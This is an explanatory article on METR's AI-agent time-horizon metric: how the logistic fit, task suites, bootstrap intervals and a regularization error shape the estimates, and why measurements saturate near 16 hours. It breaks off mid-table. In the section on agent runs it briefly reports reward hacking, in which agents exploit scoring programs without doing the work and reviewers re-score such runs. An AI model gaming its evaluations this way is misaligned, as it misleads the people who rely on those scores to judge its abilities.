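# The AI agent time-horizon metric: how it depends on its task suite and where its ceiling lies

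## What the 50 percent time horizon is and how it is calculated

The 50 percent time horizon measures an AI agent's ability as a length of human working time. An AI agent here is a language model with software tools that let it run commands, read the results and carry on over many steps. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the full method. METR has changed the set of tasks twice since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published in November 2026, gives the latest results.

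Researchers developed the time horizon because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to compare. A score is usually the percentage of questions answered correctly, and 60 percent on one test has no fixed relation to 60 percent on another. Each test also works for only a limited range of models. A 2019 model scores zero on a test hard enough for a 2025 model, and the 2025 model gets full marks on a test that suits the 2019 one. Human working time provides a single scale for both. Kwa and colleagues credit Richard Ngo, who in 2023 had already proposed rating AI systems by how long human experts would need for the tasks on which the systems can match them.

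### The tasks

The original suite holds 170 tasks from three sources.

The shortest tasks come from Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), a set of 66 single-step items that METR wrote for the suite, each taking a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the test-taker picks out the shell script from four file names, which takes about three seconds. Every model from GPT-4 onwards gets nearly all of these items right. The suite includes them to measure older models. GPT-3 scored zero on everything longer, so without very short tasks the trend could not reach back to 2019.

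HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers most of the range, with 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that run from one minute to 30 hours. A mid-length task (56 minutes) is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from a few example files. A long task (eight hours) is to write custom graphics processor code for a program that tests trading strategies on past data, with the goal of making it 30 times faster. HCAST tasks are grouped into families of similar tasks, which matters for the statistics below. For example, building a 3×3 crossword and building a 5×5 crossword belong to the same family.

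RE-Bench adds seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, each rated at eight hours. In one, the test-taker receives a language model whose embeddings (the table that turns words into numbers) are in scrambled order, and must recover as much of the model's original performance as possible.

A program scores every task in all three sets. The tasks are self-contained, meaning a competent outsider can do them from the instructions alone.

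### Human times and agent runs

METR measures a task's length by paying professionals to attempt it and timing them. It calls each attempt a baseline and the person a baseliner. The baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average, and the 2025 paper uses more than 800 of their attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Only successful attempts count towards a task's length. When a task has several, Kwa and colleagues take the geometric mean, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, rather than the two and a half an ordinary average would give. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable baseline.

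RE-Bench instead fixes the time at eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

METR then runs each AI model on every task several times, using a scaffold, a program that gives the model its tools and returns the results of its commands. The 2025 paper used about eight runs per task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page for new measurements, now gives six. Each run ends in a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a sliding scale, METR sets a pass threshold that represents human performance. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the scoring program without doing the work, and change the score where they find it.

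The result is a success rate for each agent on each task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the first version of the paper, reported that models at the time succeeded almost every time on tasks under four minutes and less than 10 percent of the time on tasks over about four hours.

### The fitted curve

To turn that pattern into one number, Kwa and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to each agent's results:

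$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task and *t* is the task's human time. Each agent has its own values of the two unknowns, *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the difference of the logarithms is zero and *σ*(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope *β* determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

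The formula is easier to grasp in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Rearranged, it becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

The whole method depends on the strong assumption that every doubling of task length multiplies the agent's odds of success by the same factor, 2 to the power −*β*, whether the step is from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

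Finding *h* and *β* is a matter of maximum likelihood: a computer searches for the pair under which the observed passes and fails would have been most probable. METR (2026), in a post on the modelling assumptions behind the metric, writes the quantity to maximise, up to a constant, as

$$\sum_{\text{tasks}} w\,\big[S \ln p + (1-S)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

where *S* is the agent's observed success rate on a task and *w* is the task's weight. The weight is one over the square root of the number of tasks in the family. A task with no relatives has a weight of 1. In a family of sixteen, each task has a weight of ¼ and the family as a whole counts for 4, so large families still have more influence than small ones, though much less than their raw numbers would give them.

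The method resembles the item-response model used in educational testing, a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together, from the answers alone. Kwa and colleagues estimate only the agents' ability and set each task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. This gives each agent's horizon directly in minutes or hours, and adding a new model to the chart leaves the others' horizons unchanged. However, the fit cannot correct for a task whose human time is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

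### The 80 percent horizon

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For 80 percent the odds must be 4 to 1, and solving for the task length gives

$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Take an agent with *h* = 120 minutes and *β* = 0.7. Its 80 percent horizon is 120 × (¼)^(1/0.7), or about 17 minutes. On an eight-hour task, four times its horizon, its odds are (¼)^0.7, or about 0.38, which is a 27 percent chance of success. The full curve looks like this:

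| Human time for the task | 2 min | 17 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 32 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted chance of success | 95% | 80% | 62% | 50% | 38% | 27% | 13% |

The chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer. This agent fails one in five 15-minute tasks but still has a better than one in four chance of completing a full day's work. The last column is for a length beyond the longest task in the suite. The formula gives a value for any length, even if the suite has no tasks of that length to check it against.

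For the real models in the 2025 paper, the 80 percent horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50 percent one, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. Both horizons come from the same *h* and *β*, so neither independently confirms the other. METR (2026), in a note on the metric's limitations by one of the paper's main authors, points out that a model's 80 percent horizon can fall when it gets better at very hard tasks, because the extra successes on those tasks flatten the whole curve. METR also rules out a 99 percent horizon on present data, because measuring one would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones among them.

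### Confidence intervals

With so few tasks, the estimated horizon depends heavily on which tasks happened to be selected. Kwa and colleagues estimate how much by using a bootstrap, which resamples their own data. They draw task families at random with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others drop out. They then resample the tasks within each chosen family and the runs within each task, and refit the curve. They repeat this 10,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons is the confidence interval. They resample families first because an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so twenty tasks from one family carry less information than twenty unrelated ones.

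The intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, the estimate on the original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's note on limitations says its author had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little sense in caring whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent above the last one. Even these intervals cover only random variation in tasks and runs. They assume that every human time is exact and that the logistic shape is correct.

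### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step puts the models on a time axis. Kwa and colleagues plot the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and draw a straight line through the points by least squares:

$$\ln h = a + b \times \text{release date}$$

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means growth by a constant percentage. The horizon doubles each time ln *h* rises by ln 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope *b*. For example, a slope of 0.00335 per day gives a doubling time of 207 days.

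In March 2025 the leading model on this chart was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about 50 minutes, and METR announced that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A year later Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, measured on a somewhat larger task suite. The revised version of METR's 2025 paper, which added OpenAI's o3, put the doubling time at 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The horizon rose from about 2 seconds for GPT-2, in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3. That is a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings in a little over six years, which is about one every six months. The fitted line gives a slightly longer doubling time because o3 lies well above it, and METR took this as a hint that progress had sped up since 2024.

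Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of this line than in any single point on it, with good reason. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, because it would most affect the newer models, which have longer horizons.

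The doubling time also depends on which years the trend line is fitted to, and press accounts sometimes confuse the versions. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the 131 days that METR (2026) found in January 2026 for models released since 2023, using its enlarged suite of 228 tasks.

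### Common misreadings

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it would take a person. The most common mistake is to read it as how long an agent can work on its own. An agent that runs for eight hours overnight does not necessarily have an eight-hour horizon. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person two hours in well under an hour.

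An agent with a two-hour horizon can have very different odds on different two-hour tasks. METR gives a breakdown for OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success therefore depended mostly on which task it was given. This means the horizon doesn't give the odds for a particular two-hour job, and trying again after a failure will often not help.

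The two hours are the time a task takes baseliners who are new to it, so METR compares these baseliners to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who already knows the project would often be much faster. The tasks are also nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's note on limitations, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when METR applied the same method to visual computer use, where the agent has to navigate a screen.

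METR has in mind long tasks whose parts depend on one another, such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel.

Several choices in this procedure can change the measured time horizon even when the model under test stays the same. One is the length of the longest tasks. Only 14 of the original 170 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable even with the enlarged suite of January 2026. The human times also matter because they set each task's position on the horizontal axis, and many of those for the longest tasks are estimates. The type of task matters because automatically scored software tasks may suit agents better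 than most work does. Finally, the fitted curve has only two adjustable parameters to describe an agent's performance on tasks ranging from three-second questions to thirty-hour projects.

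## How the logistic fit sets the number

METR fits a single logistic curve to an agent's results on all tasks, and the agent's 50 percent horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50 percent. Even tasks a hundred times shorter than the horizon help determine where the crossing falls. The suite usually has too few tasks near the horizon to find it directly, by looking for the length at which the agent passed half its runs. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) counted only 14 tasks of between one and four hours in the original suite, although the leading horizons of 2025 fell in that range.

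### Why failures on easy tasks matter so much

At the best-fitting values of *h* and *β*, the derivatives of the likelihood are zero. This gives two equations:

$$\sum w\,(S-p)=0, \qquad \sum w\,(S-p)\,(\ln h-\ln t)=0$$

*S* − *p* is the gap between the agent's actual success rate on a task and the rate on the curve. Under the first equation, the weighted gaps sum to zero across the suite, so the curve predicts as many weighted successes as the agent achieved. Under the second, they also sum to zero when each is multiplied by the task's distance from the horizon on the logarithmic scale. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, a six-hour task is one halving away and a four-minute task is about seven and a half, so a gap of a given size counts about seven and a half times as much in the second equation on the four-minute task as on the six-hour one.

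The logistic curve also approaches 100 percent quickly as tasks get shorter, and maximum likelihood heavily penalises a confident prediction that turns out wrong. Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, gives the example of an agent that passes 90 percent of a group of tasks for which the curve predicted 99.9 percent. The penalty per task is

$$-(0.9\ln 0.999+0.1\ln 0.001)\approx 0.69$$

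This is almost exactly the penalty for predicting 50 percent on the same tasks. The fit therefore penalizes an error of ten percentage points at the top of the curve about as much as an error of 40 points in the middle.

AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. These failures make the fitted curve flatter, because a flatter curve predicts more failures on easy tasks. But the total number of predicted successes still has to match the number the agent achieved, so if the curve is lower on short tasks, it has to be higher on long ones. This shortens the 80 percent horizon, which is in the range where the curve drops, and lengthens a strong agent's 50 percent horizon, which is in the range where it rises. The suite has no tasks above 30 hours, so there is little data at that end to limit the rise.

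Barry measured the size of the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time, by changing every failure on a task under 15 minutes into a success. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones. Yet the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The slope rises from about 0.6 to a little over 0.9, which gives roughly these two curves:

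| Human time for the task | 1 min | 15 min | 1 h | 4 h | 9 h | 12 h | 24 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted success, real results | 98% | 91% | 81% | 66% | 54% | 50% | 40% |
| Fitted success, no failures under 15 min | 99.7% | 97% | 89% | 68% | 50% | 43% | 29% |

The curves cross at about five and a half hours. Beyond that point the altered agent looks worse, although its results on long tasks have not changed. This is a defect in the measure, because better performance should not produce a lower score.

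The main cause is probably failures on tasks of about one to 15 minutes, rather than on the single-step SWAA items, which take people a few seconds. Barry found that leaving out the SWAA items entirely changes horizons by less than 10 percent. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50 percent horizon fell substantially in the test, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

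This affects the estimated jump between successive models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, compares the 12 hours with about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. That is an increase by a factor of 2.4, or 1.8 with the 9 hours from Barry's test. Both are large for ten weeks, but a quarter of the newer model's 12-hour horizon depends on how the curve handles the model's failures on easy tasks.

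### The regularization mistake

METR corrected an error on 3 March 2026 that had flattened the curves in a similar way. Until then its software had maximised the likelihood with an extra term:

$$C\sum w\,\big[S\ln p+(1-S)\ln(1-p)\big]-\beta^2, \qquad C=10$$

The term −*β*² lowers the total for a steep curve, so every agent's slope came out slightly too low. Statisticians often add such penalties, a practice called regularization, to stop a fit from following noise in the data. Here the penalty pulled slopes towards zero, the value at which task length makes no difference to an agent's success.

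The error raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. The reason is clearest in an exaggerated case, where the penalty is so large that the curve is almost level. The penalty does not involve *h*, so the first of the two equations above still holds, and the curve must stay close to the agent's average success rate. For a strong agent that passes 80 percent of the suite, the curve falls to 50 percent only at an enormous task length. For a weak agent that passes 20 percent, it rises to 50 percent only at a tiny fraction of a second. The real penalty was mild, but it pushed horizons in the same directions, with less effect on models in between. It also generally made 80 percent horizons too short, for strong and weak models alike.

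The correction lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Earlier models' 50 percent horizons changed less, though their 80 percent horizons changed more. METR left the penalty in its code but raised *C* to 100,000, which weights the likelihood so heavily that the penalty has no practical effect.

Because the error stretched the range of horizons at both ends, it made progress look slightly faster than it was. The effect on the doubling time was probably small. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians at Berkeley, puts GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is about seven and a half doublings longer. A 20 percent error in the Opus 4.6 figure is about a third of a doubling, so it changes the doubling time between the two models by about 4 percent.

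### Other curves through the same results

Correcting the mistake did not remove the fit's sensitivity to easy tasks. Barry therefore tried eleven other ways to fit the same results, to show how much the answers could vary. Barry did not tune each one carefully and warns that some may contain mistakes.

The simplest alternative gives all AI models the same slope, estimated from all their results together. Each model still has its own horizon, but a few odd failures can no longer flatten its curve. Barry arrived at this version from the regularization mistake. Since pulling slopes towards zero made little sense, he tried pulling them towards their average, which seemed reasonable. Predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, and in the limit this gives every model the same slope.

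Other alternatives keep a separate slope for each model and make failures on easy tasks less surprising. The "reliability ceiling" multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has a failure rate of at least one in 200. Barry took the figure loosely from research on how often people fail at trivial tasks. A more drastic option replaces the logistic function with the Cauchy curve,

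$$f(x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan(x)$$

which approaches 100 percent much more slowly. At *x* = 5 the logistic function leaves a 0.7 percent chance of failure and the Cauchy curve leaves 6.3 percent. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail, and treats an agent's failure at a task as a death. On short tasks its failure rate shrinks by about the same factor with each halving of length, much as the logistic curve's does, so there is little reason to expect it to fix the problem with easy tasks.

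The beta-binomial version drops the assumption that repeated runs on a task are independent. It adds the reliability ceiling and lets the agent's chance of success on each task differ somewhat from the curve's prediction, with all runs on the task sharing that chance. If the expected success rate is 99 percent and runs are independent, the chance that an agent fails six runs out of six is one in a trillion. Under Barry's version it is about six in a million, which is still very unlikely but far less damaging to the fit. There is clear evidence of some dependence between runs. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, an agent's runs on a task would all pass or all fail about 60 percent of the time, whereas the actual figure is 83 percent.

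Least squares minimizes the squared difference between predicted and observed success rates instead of maximizing the likelihood. It penalizes errors at the top of the curve much less. If an agent passes 90 percent of a group of tasks, least squares penalizes a prediction of 50 percent 16 times as heavily as one of 99.9 percent, whereas maximum likelihood penalizes the two equally. Barry used least squares with both the logistic and the Cauchy curve.

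The last four methods use no fixed formula. One takes the average success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. Another, LOESS, fits a short straight line around each length, using half the data and giving nearby tasks more weight. The other two, a monotone spline made of smoothly joined pieces and an isotonic fit, use a flexible curve that cannot rise as tasks get longer. These methods limit the influence of distant tasks, but they need enough tasks close to the horizon. When Barry added random noise to the task lengths, the LOESS curve for Opus 4.6 sometimes never fell to 50 percent.

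For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differ by a factor of about 1.5 at 50 percent and about 2 at 80 percent. Other models generally vary less. Barry's tables imply these approximate values for four of the curves:

| Curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic, own slope | 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11 h 15 min | 1 h 15 min |
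| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Logistic with shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min |

The reliability ceiling makes surprisingly little difference, probably because a built-in failure rate of one in 200 is too small to account for the failures that flatten Opus 4.6's curve. The shared slope has a much larger effect, giving a horizon close to the 9 hours from the test in which Opus 4.6 passed every short task. The shared fit implies a slope of about 0.84, compared with 0.6 when Opus 4.6 is fitted with its own slope. The models in the 2025 paper had slopes between about 0.8 and 1, so Opus 4.6's curve is flatter than theirs.

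METR's estimate of the 50 percent horizon is at the upper end of the range. Barry found that reasonable alternatives to METR's method lower the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. One would expect both changes if the standard curve is too flat.

### Which curve predicts best

A more flexible curve always fits the data it was tuned on at least as well, so a fair comparison needs data left out of the fit. Barry used leave-one-family-out cross-validation. For each pairing of an AI model and a task family, Barry removed the model's runs on that family, fitted the curve to the remaining data, and compared its predictions with the removed results. Removing one task at a time would have made the test too easy, because the missing result could largely be predicted from the rest of the family. Barry scored the predictions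 by squared error and by likelihood.

The shared slope did best on both scores. LOESS, the Weibull curve and most of the logistic versions, including METR's own, came next and did about equally well. AI models may differ in how quickly their success falls with task length, but about 80 task families are too few to measure the difference well for each model. Fitting a separate slope for each model picks up a lot of chance variation, which worsens predictions on new tasks more than capturing any true difference improves them.

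Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison on 26 AI models and 228 tasks, dividing the task families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in twelve ways, combining four measures of error with three weightings of tasks. The shared slope predicted better than separate slopes on eleven of the twelve scores. The exception used the measure that tests the 50 percent horizon most directly, by counting failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. Separate slopes did better on this measure when every task had equal weight, but worse under the two weightings that reduce the influence of large families. The evidence for the shared slope is therefore good overall but a little weaker for the 50 percent horizon itself.

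More flexible curves might still do better if AI models shared them too. Barry's spline did not perform best, and Nguyen and Fithian think this is because Barry fitted a separate one for each model. They instead fit one spline for all models, which lets difficulty rise unevenly with human time. Its point estimates beat the plain shared slope on all twelve scores. Most of the gain is for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the curves are nearly the same for the strongest models.

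Cross-validation is also a weaker test for the newest models, because it averages over the whole suite and only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite are eight hours or longer. A curve can score best by predicting well on tasks of a few minutes or an hour and still be wrong about where success falls to one half on tasks that take days.

If all agents shared one slope *β*, the 80 percent horizon would also add no information beyond the 50 percent horizon, because it would be a fixed fraction of it, a little under a fifth at a slope of 0.84. The two trends would therefore have the same doubling time.

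### The 80 percent horizon depends more on the model

A more fundamental change to the statistical model makes the 80 percent horizon much more uncertain. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, refitted the data with a Bayesian item-response model, which estimates how hard each task is for AI instead of assuming that all tasks of one length are equally hard. The 80 percent horizon can then be either the length at which an agent has an 80 percent chance of success on a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it has that chance on a task picked at random. The second horizon is shorter because, at high success rates, hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimates 21 minutes for the average task and 0.8 minutes for the random one, compared with METR's estimate of about 15 minutes.

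Moss concluded that METR had overstated 80 percent horizons by about a factor of ten. In the comments under the post, a member of METR replied that its curve already reflects the spread in difficulty, since the results at one hour include both easy and hard one-hour tasks. Moss conceded having wrongly described METR's figure as the horizon for a task of average difficulty. A statistician who works with METR agreed that the random-task definition was right, but had built another Bayesian model that gave 80 percent horizons twice as long as METR's for recent models. The statistician suspected that Moss's model had treated errors in researchers' estimates of human times as real differences in difficulty.

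For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, this puts METR's 42 minutes between Moss's 5 minutes and a figure of roughly an hour and a half. An 80 percent horizon depends heavily on statistical assumptions that are not visible in the headline figure, even though it sounds like the more cautious number to plan around. The doubling time is much more stable. Moss's model gives 4.3 months, with a 95 percent interval of 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's 131 days.

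### Does it help that the alternatives stay inside the intervals?

Overall, Barry judges that reasonable choices of curve generally keep horizons inside METR's published confidence intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable fits give horizons of roughly 8 to 12 hours, which is inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra cites.

But falling inside the interval is a weak test, because the interval is wide enough to include a horizon of 50 hours. Barry acknowledges how wide the intervals are. The agreement shows only that the choice of curve matters less than a very large uncertainty from another source.

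The intervals also assume a logistic curve, because every round of the bootstrap fits the same formula. If that formula makes strong models' horizons too long, it tends to do so in every round, which adds an error beyond the uncertainty about tasks. Most alternative formulas give recent models shorter horizons, so the direction of the error is known and the estimate should be lower. Considering only the choice of curve, 8 or 9 hours is a better estimate for Opus 4.6 than 12, because the shared slope predicted new tasks best and the test on easy tasks supports the same conclusion.

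A free slope may partly explain why the interval is so wide. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.3 times the lower end. When a bootstrap round draws several easy tasks that the agent failed, the curve flattens and the horizon can become very long. A shared slope would limit this flattening and probably lower the upper end.

Some of Nguyen and Fithian's alternative horizon estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fall outside METR's original 95 percent intervals. These are mostly GPT-4-era models, for which the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon.

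## What happens when models pass most of the longest tasks

Measuring an agent's time horizon well requires tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. Successes on the shorter tasks and failures on the longer ones together determine where the fitted curve crosses 50 percent. An agent that passes more than half of even the longest tasks has too few failures to pin down that point, and its curve crosses 50 percent somewhere beyond the longest task. The formula still gives a horizon in hours, but only by extrapolating the curve to task lengths for which the suite has no data.

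### How a few points become many hours

Solving the logistic formula for the horizon gives

$$h = t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the longest tasks in a suite all take 16 hours, and the horizon is estimated only from the agent's pass rate *p* on those tasks. The table gives the resulting horizon for a slope of 0.6, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, and for a steeper slope of 0.9.

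| Pass rate on 16-hour tasks | 40% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 75% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon with *β* = 0.6 | 8 h | 22 h | 31 h | 45 h | 100 h | 161 h |
| Horizon with *β* = 0.9 | 10 h | 20 h | 25 h | 32 h | 54 h | 75 h |

At the flatter slope, 20 points of pass rate separate a horizon of 22 hours from one of 100. The sensitivity also grows as the agent improves. Differentiating the formula gives

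$$\frac{d\ln h}{dp} = \frac{1}{\beta\,p\,(1-p)}$$

and *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks as *p* moves away from one half. With a slope of 0.6, going from 50 to 60 percent doubles the horizon, while going from 75 to 85 percent nearly triples it.

If the suite has only five 16-hour tasks, each accounts for 20 percentage points of the success rate at that length. An agent that passes two of them has a horizon of 8 hours, one that passes three has 31 hours, and one that passes four has 161 hours. For an agent that passes all five, the formula gives no finite horizon. Running each task several times helps only a little, because an agent's runs on the same task usually all pass or all fail.

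METR's real fit is less fragile than this because it uses the whole suite. But the shorter tasks help locate a crossing at 50 or 100 hours only if the logistic shape still holds at that length, which no task in the suite can test.

### The intervals as models neared the top

The time horizon has no maximum, and when models pass most of the longest tasks, its confidence interval widens, mostly upwards. On most other benchmarks, scores bunch near a maximum instead. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. About 6.5 percent of its questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent, and leading models have scored between 88 and 93 percent since 2024.

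These are METR's figures for five models on the enlarged suite of January 2026, called TH1.1:

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 h | 1.2 to 3.4 h | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 h | 2 to 8 h | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 h | 2.8 to 12 h | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, as first published | 14.5 h | 6 to 98 h | 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 5.5 |
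| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | at most 3.4 |

The first four rows predate the regularization fix of March 2026, which is why Opus 4.6 appears twice. The upper end of its first interval is 98 hours, more than three times the length of the longest task in the suite.

The clearest evidence that a shortage of long tasks causes the widening comes from Opus 4.5, which METR measured on two suites. The original suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 20 to 21 hours, or 4.4 times the estimate. When METR published that figure, it said it would be surprised by a true horizon above 20 hours, given its experience with the model and the model's results elsewhere. On the enlarged suite, which has 31 such tasks, the upper end fell to 12 hours. METR had also changed its testing software, but the added tasks explain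 the drop, because the original tasks gave an upper end of about 21 hours on both the old and new software.

METR released the enlarged suite on 29 January 2026, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the suite as nearly saturated.

Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. A simple count would suggest a smaller change, since one task in 31 is worth about three percentage points, which at a slope of 0.6 changes the horizon by about a quarter. Becker's range is probably wider because one result can also change the slope, and because a task with no related tasks in the suite has more weight than one from a large family.

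Mythos Preview looks like an exception, because its interval is narrower than that of Opus 4.6 even though it is the stronger model. The bootstrap assumes a logistic curve, so an agent with a steeper curve gets a narrower interval even when the suite has hardly any tasks near its horizon. The narrower interval therefore doesn't mean that the suite measures Mythos Preview better. In the first table, raising the slope from 0.6 to 0.9 shrinks the range of horizons for pass rates of 55 to 75 percent from 22 to 100 hours down to 20 to 54 hours. Mythos Preview may have a steeper curve, perhaps because it failed fewer easy tasks, and that would explain its narrower interval.

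### What the short tasks contribute

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April 2026, argues that most of the 228 tasks add almost no information about the task length at which Opus 4.6's success rate falls to 50 percent, because the model passes nearly all of them. It passed 98 percent of the 82 tasks under four minutes and 94 percent of those between 16 minutes and about an hour.

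That would be true of a method that looked only at tasks near the horizon. But in METR's fit, failures on short tasks raised Opus 4.6's horizon from 9 hours to 12, because the suite has too few long tasks to outweigh them. The problem is therefore somewhat worse than the post suggests.

The post also criticizes the intervals as too wide to separate models of obviously different ability, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But overlap between intervals is a poor test of whether two models differ, because all models face the same tasks. A bootstrap round that happens to draw hard tasks lowers all the horizons together and may hardly change the models' order. A METR employee replied under the post that differences between models are generally significant for this reason. METR's note on limitations makes a weaker claim, that the error bars on comparisons are "a bit smaller".

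When two models' horizons are near the length of the suite's longest tasks, a comparison can still show which model is better. The ratio of their horizons is much less reliable, since both estimates may depend on the same extrapolation.

### The 16-hour warning

On 8 May 2026, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

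The lengths of the tasks make a limit in that region plausible. METR's published breakdown counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more but gives no separate count for 16 hours. Five of the 31 are RE-Bench problems, which METR sets at exactly eight hours, so at most 26 are longer than that, and none exceeds 30 hours. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, a 30-hour task is almost four doublings longer than its horizon, and at a slope of 0.6 its predicted pass rate on such a task is about 16 percent. With a 16-hour horizon, the gap is less than one doubling and the predicted pass rate is 41 percent, which would take far more than a handful of tasks to distinguish from 50 percent.

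Sixteen hours is not a sharp boundary, though. The METR employee who answered the April critique said that Opus 4.6, estimated at 12 hours, was already "beyond the ability of METR to accurately measure" on this suite. The lower end of an interval can also be reliable even when the point estimate isn't.

METR's page lists several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, without time horizons. METR attributes such gaps to limited capacity, so a missing horizon does not necessarily mean that a model is too capable for the suite to measure.

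### Four problems behind the result for Opus 4.6

In a March 2026 note for METR, Barry recomputed every horizon from the suite's private tasks alone, which is a good test of how few tasks can decide a result. Barry excluded the public tasks because anyone can read their instructions and solutions, so an AI company could have trained on them, deliberately or by accident. They make up about 15 percent of the suite: one of the 66 SWAA items, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench problems.

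Most 50 percent horizons moved by no more than 5 to 10 percent, some up and some down. The horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. To find out why, Barry compared it with Opus 4.5 on the public tasks that the older model did not already pass every time. The two models differed on these five:

| Public task | Opus 4.5 passed | Opus 4.6 passed |
|---|---|---|
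| RE-Bench: train a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: get a language model to solve contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: work out a scaling law from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repair a model with scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |
| HCAST: find the formula behind a set of data | 0% | 83% |

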